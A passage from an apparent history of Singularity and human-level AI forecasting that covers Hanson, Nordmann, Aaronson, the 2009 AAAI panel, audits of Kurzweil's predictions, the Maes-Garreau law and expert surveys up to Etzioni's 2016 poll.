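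He pictured human tasks as land and machine tasks as a rising sea. The water had been rising for centuries, but machines had so far displaced fairly few workers and mostly raised the incomes of others. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised that of machinists and designers. Machines close to human ability would bring the water to the edge of a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs. Growth would speed up because factories can make machine workers faster than parents can raise children, computers get cheaper every year, and a larger computer industry would improve them faster.

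Hanson expected the machines to be copies of human brains, scanned neuron by neuron and run as software. By his argument, machines that matched people would be enough for explosive growth, however they were built and even without superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. That makes his theory easier to test than Good's, because the evidence would appear in ordinary economic statistics. The historical data he used showed roughly steady growth from 1950 to 2003, with no acceleration that anyone could credit to computers.

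Hanson later noted that the published opening was bolder than his final draft. He had written that a new growth jump "may" come in the time of his readers' grandchildren, but in the printed version he expected it. He was also sad that, apart from Vinge, the contributors hardly responded to one another.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and better contraception. He attributed the steep rise in output since 1750 to capitalism and the division of labour, and thought it was a mistake to treat that rise as a measure of technical progress.

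Nordmann chose the inventions himself, so this part of his case has the same weakness as Kurzweil's lists of milestones. One reader replied below the article with a long list of changes since 1957, from pacemakers to satellite navigation.

Nordmann's objection to extrapolation is stronger. Moore's law lasted partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and nobody had made such a plan for medicine or brain science. He gave the example of devices that let people control a computer by thought. Their transmission rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006, and enthusiasts projected that it would match speech by 2020. If the rate had kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have reached 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, by about 2013. In 2021 a team at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that an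 implant had enabled a paralysed man to write 90 characters a minute, perhaps an eighth of that speed. The devices had improved a great deal, but Nordmann was right to distrust the schedule.

In the same issue, Vinge agreed that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment", but he thought they could still show that something was possible. He repeated that, barring catastrophe, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. Nordmann did not discuss the possibility that machines might take over research, so his essay counts against Kurzweil's curves but not against Good's argument. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) see disputes over the future of AI as largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That describes Hanson and Nordmann well, since neither said much about how AI systems worked.

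### Aaronson's guess of centuries

Later in 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's book in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He found nothing in the idea of a Singularity that broke the laws of physics. His main objection came from his own field, the theory of computation, where researchers can state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. He thought the path to human-level AI was full of such questions.

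He had also worked on AI as a student, programming robots to play football for a Cornell team. He said this taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, with some chance of a surprise.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance for knowledge that the problem was hard. His example was powered flight, which looked fifty years away or impossible both a century and five years before it was achieved. The reply is a good one because Aaronson had compared researchers to climbers who cannot see the summit through fog, and such climbers have no grounds for saying that it is centuries away. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky had no grounds for saying that it was near, and he did not say so.

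Aaronson also attacked Vinge's idea that people could not understand a superintelligence. Above a low threshold of complexity, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so people might be able to follow a faster mind, though only "in extreme slow motion". This would make the future after a superintelligence understandable in principle, but it would help little with forecasting. People would need 10,000 years to work through one year of thought by a mind running 10,000 times faster, too late for a forecast to be useful.

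### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, one of Aaronson's AI teachers at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, a leading figure in machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team's robot car had won a desert race in 2005; and Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google's deep-learning team two years later. The panel's terms of reference mentioned Good and Vinge.

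After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association with scientific responsibility but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had paused their experiments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and many AI researchers found the pace a little disappointing.

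The interim report of August 2009 recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup studying these possibilities wanted AI researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable. Some panelists also called for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence, hoping this would help people judge how likely each kind was.

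These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because researchers who still needed to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood were hardly ready to reassure the public about it. The chairs gave few reasons for the scepticism and no dates, probabilities or vote count. "Unlikely" might have meant a 1% or a 30% chance this century, so later events can't show exactly how right or wrong the panel was. The report is weak evidence about whether a Singularity will happen, though it is good evidence that leading AI researchers of 2009 did not take the idea very seriously.

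The members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but more specific about nearer dangers. They warned that malicious software might one day learn about individuals over long periods and then act against them, and they wanted work on defences to begin before anyone tried it.

About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

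Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built programs that could plan, search and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Nothing could, and Selman said that even Thrun's winning car had driven "blind". Once machines could perceive the world, all those older methods became more useful. He gave much of the credit to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more data and computing power. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this advance and that many had given up on neural networks.

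The panel included people who knew the technology as well as anyone, yet they did not foresee the change that would transform their subject within a few years. That is a serious mark against expert opinion in 2009. The episode also supports Moravec's view that progress in AI depends largely on hardware. But people changed their minds because of evidence that machines could do more of what people do. No AI system of that time was designing its successor, so the case for an intelligence explosion was not much stronger than before.

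### Polls at two conferences

Two small surveys asked for probabilities as well as dates. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom received replies from 35 of the 41 participants at a conference on machine intelligence at Oxford in January 2011. Each person gave the years by which they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows the median answers.

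| Conference | Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | AI passes a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The typical Oxford participant saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, but also a 10% chance that it would take until after 2150. Reporting only the 2050 date would leave out how uncertain that participant was.

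At AGI-09 the researchers also asked about AI that could do an eight-year-old's schoolwork, produce Nobel-quality science or surpass human abilities. The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but otherwise disagreed on the order. They expected $100 billion of extra funding to bring the dates forward by only a few years. Neither table entry covers an intelligence explosion, since a machine could pass a Turing test without speeding up research.

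Selection bias is the main problem with both polls. People who travel to a conference on AGI usually think it can be built, and many hope to build it themselves, so the polls mostly missed those who thought it impossible. The samples were also tiny. If the 21 people at AGI-09 had been a random sample of all AI researchers, their answers would have shown only, with about 95% confidence, that the true median lay between the sixth-earliest and sixth-latest answers. Because they were not a random sample, even that range is weak evidence about the field.

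The people running such polls often belonged to the same circle. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Müller and Bostrom, mentions an informal survey that Bruce Klein ran in August 2007. Klein worked with the Singularity Institute and with Novamente, an AI company that Ben Goertzel had founded. These ties didn't necessarily distort the answers, but they probably affected who heard about the survey.

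KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009), an open web poll, collected 144 votes from readers of a data-mining website in August 2009. Of the voters, 42% said machines would never become smarter than people. The other 58% chose among three answers in which machines overtook people, and most of them picked the one in which nobody could control the Singularity. The poll didn't ask when this would happen. It also had no option for smarter machines without a Singularity, so anyone who agreed with Hawkins had to pick an answer that misrepresented their view.

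### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain-research institute, wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" for *Technology Review* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that a Singularity might happen one day but thought Kurzweil's date of 2045 was far too early.

Allen and Greaves argued that accelerating returns is not a law of physics but a summary of past rates of progress, which could stop holding. Faster computers would also not be enough, because someone would have to write software as capable as a human mind. They believed that nobody could do this without first understanding in depth how the brain produces thought. They expected that understanding to come slowly, because the closer scientists look at a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves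 called this the "complexity brake". They believed people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He compared technology to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the overall pressure follows a simple law. He wrote that individual inventions may stall, but that the price of computation had fallen smoothly for more than a century.

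He then argued that software improves too, and cited an example from a report by advisers to the US president. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about one minute by 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Algorithm speed had therefore doubled about once a year, and processor speed every 18 months.

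Kurzweil addressed the brain's complexity by considering the size of the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. He thought compression could reduce that to 50 million, with perhaps half describing the brain. A design of 25 million bytes is too small to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat a few simple patterns many times, and that scientists could hope to understand those patterns.

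Neither side proved its case. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve very fast on a well-defined problem, where everyone can measure success. Nobody in 2011 could define thinking that precisely. The genome limits the length of the brain's inherited design, but a short design may still be hard to find. The rules of Go fit on a page, but programmers took decades to write a program that beat the best players. A brain also learns for years from its surroundings, and none of that information is in the genome.

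Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about neuroscience. In 2008 the biologist Gerald Rubin, whose institute was mapping the fruit fly's brain, had called the task a 20-year problem. *The Singularity* quotes him as saying that solving it would bring scientists "one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind". Researchers published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024. They are still far from producing one of a human brain, and the deep understanding of thought that Kurzweil expected by about 2030 is not in sight.

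Allen and Greaves were wrong to assume that AI had to wait for a scientific understanding of human cognition. In 2012, a year after the exchange, a neural network trained on about 1.2 million pictures won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its makers borrowed a rough idea of connected neurons and let the network learn the rest from examples, without needing a theory of human vision. This result removed the strongest reason Allen and Greaves had given for placing the Singularity beyond 2100.

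The complexity brake could still apply in another form, because AI systems that do research may face the problem Hanson raised in 1998, that each improvement takes more work than the last. Allen and Greaves did not estimate how fast the difficulty grows, and Kurzweil's example of the planning problem comes from a period when people still invented all the algorithms.

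## First audits of the futurists' record, 2010 to 2022

By 2010 the target dates of many predictions in Kurzweil's books had passed, and people began to score them. Their estimates of the share that came true ranged from 7% to 94%. Other researchers collected dated forecasts of human-level AI and checked them for signs of bias.

Most of the scored predictions were about gadgets, telephones and schools. They test Kurzweil's method over ten or twenty years, and only indirectly test his date of 2045 for the Singularity.

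### Kurzweil's score for himself

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, Kurzweil described what life would be like in 2009. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of these predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, and that 102 of them (94%) were right or nearly right. That October he published a full review. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, now counted 147 predictions in the same book and marked them as follows:

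- 115 correct (78%)
- 12 "essentially correct" (8%)
- 17 partially correct (12%)
- 3 wrong (2%)

The first two groups contain 127 predictions, or 86% of the total. His score nine months earlier was 94%. The book and the judge were the same, but he had since divided the text more finely, and the number of predictions outside the top two groups had risen from 6 to 20.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within another year or two. He argued that his forecasts were for decades rather than single years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He wrote that if a computer first passed the Turing test in 2033, he would lose his bet with Kapor, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

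That is reasonable for readers who want a general picture of the future, but less so for anyone who relies on the dates. Kurzweil himself believed that most inventions fail because of bad timing. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed. IBM's Sequoia reached the figure in 2012, three years late. For a quantity that doubles every year, a three-year delay is the same error as an eightfold shortfall, though it sounds much smaller.

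Other futurists have rated their own forecasts about as generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one compared Kurzweil's results with a review of his own team's forecasts from the 1990s, in which he had judged 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, a total of 88%.

### Rennie's objection

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, examined Kurzweil's record in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He complained that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

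His main example was Kurzweil's prediction, in a February 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil's defenders could say he meant that computing would move into phones, tablets and other small devices, which it did. But BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so on that reading the prediction had already come true when he made it.

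Rennie also found Kurzweil exaggerating. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that "many if not most" new semiconductors were three-dimensional. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other chips.

Some of the successes were also less original than they looked. Kurzweil's admirers praised him for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, which people in France were already doing. The French government had begun handing out free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. This makes Kurzweil's correct prediction weaker evidence of foresight.

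Some of Kurzweil's predictions were precise, despite Rennie's charge of vagueness. They include the supercomputer forecast and an earlier forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Kurzweil also predicted that the economy would keep expanding up to 2009, when the United States was in its deepest recession since the 1930s. The New Atlantis singled out that prediction from a *Forbes* review by Alex Knapp, who judged most of the predictions for 2009 wrong.

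### How a strict and a lenient judge would mark the same prediction

The largest differences come from words such as "typically", "routinely" and "computer". The table shows three predictions for 2009. Kurzweil marked the first as essentially correct and the other two as correct.

| Prediction | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Nearly true. A phone, camera, music player, laptop and printer each contain at least one processor, and wireless links can connect many of them | False. Few people carried more than two or three such devices, and most of these did not communicate with one another |
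| Telephone calls routinely include high-resolution moving images | True. Skype had more than 500 million users and let them make video calls free of charge | False. Most US mobile networks did not offer video calls, and an ordinary call was still only sound |
| Most portable computers do not have keyboards | True. Phones, cameras and music players are all portable computers | False. To a reader in 1999 a portable computer was a laptop, and laptops still had keyboards |

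The strict judge has the better case on the first two predictions. Kurzweil reached nearly a dozen computers by including the machines on a person's desk, and he expected multi-core processors to take the total past twelve because he counted each core as a computer. He supported the second prediction by citing Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010, after the deadline.

The third is harder to judge. Kurzweil pointed out that his original text described devices that make phone calls, go on the web and give directions, which is a fair description of a smartphone. But someone who had read only the sentence about keyboards would probably not have pictured one.

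### The volunteer audits

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted judges other than Kurzweil and his critics. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on a futurology forum. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered returned assessments.

Each judge received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as he or she liked, from 10 to all 172. They made 531 assessments in total, about three for each statement. The scale had five points: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Armstrong gave the full instructions in the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*. The most important were:

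- Allow two extra years, so that anything true in the United States by 2011 counts.
- Decide what a vague word would have meant to a reader in 1999, and do not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt.
- Judge each statement separately from its neighbours.
- Do not mark a statement down for being obvious.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported that 42% of the assessments rated Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46% rated them false or weakly false. In the remaining 12% or so, the judge could not decide. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

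The gap between 86% and 42% is too large for differences in counting to explain. Suppose Armstrong had only split some of Kurzweil's 147 predictions into smaller parts, and the volunteer judges had agreed with Kurzweil about all 127 successes. Each success would have produced at least one true statement, so at least 127 of the 172 statements (74%) would have been true. Lateness also explains little, because the judges allowed two extra years. Most of the gap must come from disagreements about what the words meant or how widespread a technology was. The judges could have been wrong about how widespread a technology was too, since they did not have to study the evidence Kurzweil had collected.

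Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise its score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first half false and the second half true, but objected that the second half was trivial. Those marks give a score of 50% for a prediction that would have failed if judged as a whole.

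The bigger weakness is that no one knew what score an ordinary well-informed person would have achieved. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance because the statements were so specific, but he could not calculate what chance would give. A forecaster can also raise the percentage by adding safe predictions. For example, one of the statements counted as true was that nanoengineering would not yet be a practical technology.

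In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four judges returned 3,078 assessments. They rated the statements true or weakly true in about 24% of assessments and false or weakly false in about 65%, with roughly half of all assessments being "false" rather than "weakly false".

The judges were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These concerned virtual reality and artificial touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that special lenses project into the eyes. The highest-rated statement was that a human underclass would still exist. The next was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost their every move, which was a much more impressive prediction to make in 1999.

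Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions may only have been early. Readers of the second audit suggested that he was about ten years too optimistic, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Counting from 1999, the doubling rule would move 2029 to 2059 and 2045 to 2091. Armstrong doubted that any single correction would fit, and the pattern of errors supports him. As one reader noted under the first post, Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. He was wrong about carbon nanotube chips, but he correctly predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which few experts in 1999 would have expected. That success matters more for a forecast about AI than his failures on wearable gadgets.

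### Luu's review of futurists

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu compared Kurzweil with other forecasters, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the people himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu could not give the others a meaningful percentage because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. They included Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* and, in Luu's view, tended to declare trends important just before they stopped.

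Luu's figure for Kurzweil and the volunteers' 42% measure different things. Luu scored a Wikipedia list of predictions that drew on several of Kurzweil's books. Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had linked to that list when he repeated the claim of 86%.

| Judge | Material | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
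| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Predictions from several books | 7% |

The volunteers' figures deserve the most weight because Armstrong fixed the statements and the rules in advance and none of the judges was assessing their own predictions. Kurzweil was right somewhat less than half the time when predicting ten years ahead and about a quarter of the time when predicting twenty years ahead.

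Luu was more interested in why forecasters fail. He thought the worst of them applied one big idea to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. Kurzweil's big idea was exponential growth, and Luu accused him of rounding numbers up to fit it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. People would then gain remaining years faster than they used them up. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the turning point from 2011 to 2029.

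For contrast, Luu added some forecasters whom he remembered as good. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft were vague about dates but very accurate about which technologies would matter. All of them knew their industry well. Luu admitted that this comparison is weak evidence, because he chose these people knowing that they had done well. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. His record shows sound judgement about which bets to take, but a forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will fail to predict it when it happens.

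### Ninety-five dated forecasts of AI

While Armstrong was organising the first audit, he was also studying forecasts of AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when it would reach human level. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year to compare them.

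Armstrong coded each forecast as a single date. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If someone dated only a lesser form of AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. These choices can shift a forecast substantially. AI Impacts later pointed out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule places them 50 years apart.

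The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, given in 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had clustered around similar intervals. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else. This fitted general research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do well at tasks that they repeat often and that give them quick feedback. Forecasting human-level AI offers neither advantage.

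That widely repeated conclusion rests on a mistaken comparison. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached the forecast, in which "expert authority" was one option. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

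Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups also differ in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 forecasts. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group was more accurate. As with the AGI-09 poll, people who already expected AGI were probably the most likely to work on it.

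The cluster around twenty years is also less damning than it sounds, because it is a reason to doubt that forecasters knew the date but not to expect AI later than they said. Twenty years is a convenient distance, close enough to make the work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. An answer that people always give carries little information, but it can still be right. A forecaster who said "16 to 25 years" in 2005 was pointing to 2021 to 2030, a far better guess than the same words were in 1965.

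### The Maes-Garreau law

Another common suspicion is that people predict the Singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to live for ever by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993 she plotted the dates they gave for this against the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for every man.

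Maes did not publish the result or keep the data. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, tried again with forecasts of the Singularity and described the outcome in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. He named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. In Kelly's version, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime.

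Kelly's evidence was weak. Half of the forecasters on his chart predicted a Singularity within their lifetimes, but only if he assumed they would live to 100. On that assumption, a 45-year-old has 55 years left, which is long enough to fit most forecasts of any kind. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicted, so his forecast supports the law if people live to 100 but contradicts it if they live to 80.

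Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version of the claim, that people predict AI will arrive around the time of their own death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the idea differently, by checking whether older people predicted much shorter waits for AI. If people aimed for the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. Wishful thinking about death therefore does not seem to have driven forecasts of human-level AI. It may still affect forecasts of mind uploading, which Maes studied and which would save a life more directly. Nobody has repeated her test with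 data that others can check.

### The reputation of early AI forecasts

Sceptics often argue that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research and charities. He read several histories of the field and traced many of the famous forecasts to their original sources.

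He found one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. Good's dates are a fair example. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

But people often exaggerate how bad the forecasts of that period were. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Critics often quote this, usually without the surrounding passage, in which he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless, giving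 Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The most vocal forecasters of the time were evidently more optimistic than the field as a whole.

The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly in expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring a computer order. Investors lost money when the boom ended, but few researchers had promised human-level AI. The Singularity Institute found only three forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against exaggeration.

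The case for discounting every forecast of human-level AI rests mainly on one episode, half a century old. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt those early forecasts, arguing that the methods then in use could not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judged him largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and thought that he himself would probably have found the argument persuasive in the 1960s, though he could not be sure.

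Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the forecast collection. About 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the forecasts belonged to the same social network as many of the forecasters, and people with other contacts might have found a different set. People who volunteer a forecast in public may also differ from those who answer a question. When AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade.

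## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2023

Collections of published forecasts leave out people who never published one. Researchers can include them by choosing a group of AI specialists in advance and sending a survey to all of them. Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies in 2012 and 2013, and a survey ten years later received 2,778. Later surveys also included a question about whether technological progress would speed up once machines could match people.

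### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out their questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided the word "singularity" because it might have associated them with a particular set of opinions. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), their name for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they approached about 550 people in four groups:

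- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy
- participants in two conferences on AGI at Oxford in December 2012
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

Each person gave the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The table shows the median answers.

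| Group | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
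| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall date of 2040 is eight to ten years earlier than the date from three of the four groups, because the AGI participants, who gave the earlier date, sent in 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom gave the result as 2040 to 2050, which is a fairer summary. The same imbalance raises the overall estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years to 75%, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. The medians also leave out people who ticked "never", which 4% did for the 50% chance and 16.5% did for the 90% chance.

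Respondents also picked the lines of research they expected to contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks had 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, and the advances of the next decade came mainly from combining these three. The groups differed most over copying the brain in software, the route Hanson expected. It was chosen by 46% of the AGI participants and none of the most-cited authors.

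In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from leading AI researchers. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and more than 500 readers of a news website, using the same definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the robotics specialists and 2039 among the readers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, taken together, had answered much like interested members of the public. The AGI participants in their survey do not explain the whole gap between its results and those of Walsh's experts, since even its most-cited authors had said 2050.

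### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, also suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he polled 193 fellows of AAAI, the society whose panel had doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009. Eighty replied, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks. Etzioni asked one question, when superintelligence would arrive, and defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He offered four answers:

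- in the next 10 years (0%)
- in the next 10 to 25 years (7.5%)
- in more than 25 years (67.5%)
- never (25%)

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5% of the fellows counted as sceptics. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Inverse used the poll to reassure its readers that the Singularity was decades away.

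The wording accounts for most of the apparent scepticism. A respondent who shared the median views of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that, would have ticked "more than 25 years", because 25 years from the poll was 2041. Someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000 would have ticked the same answer. One fellow who chose it commented that superintelligence would take "centuries most likely".

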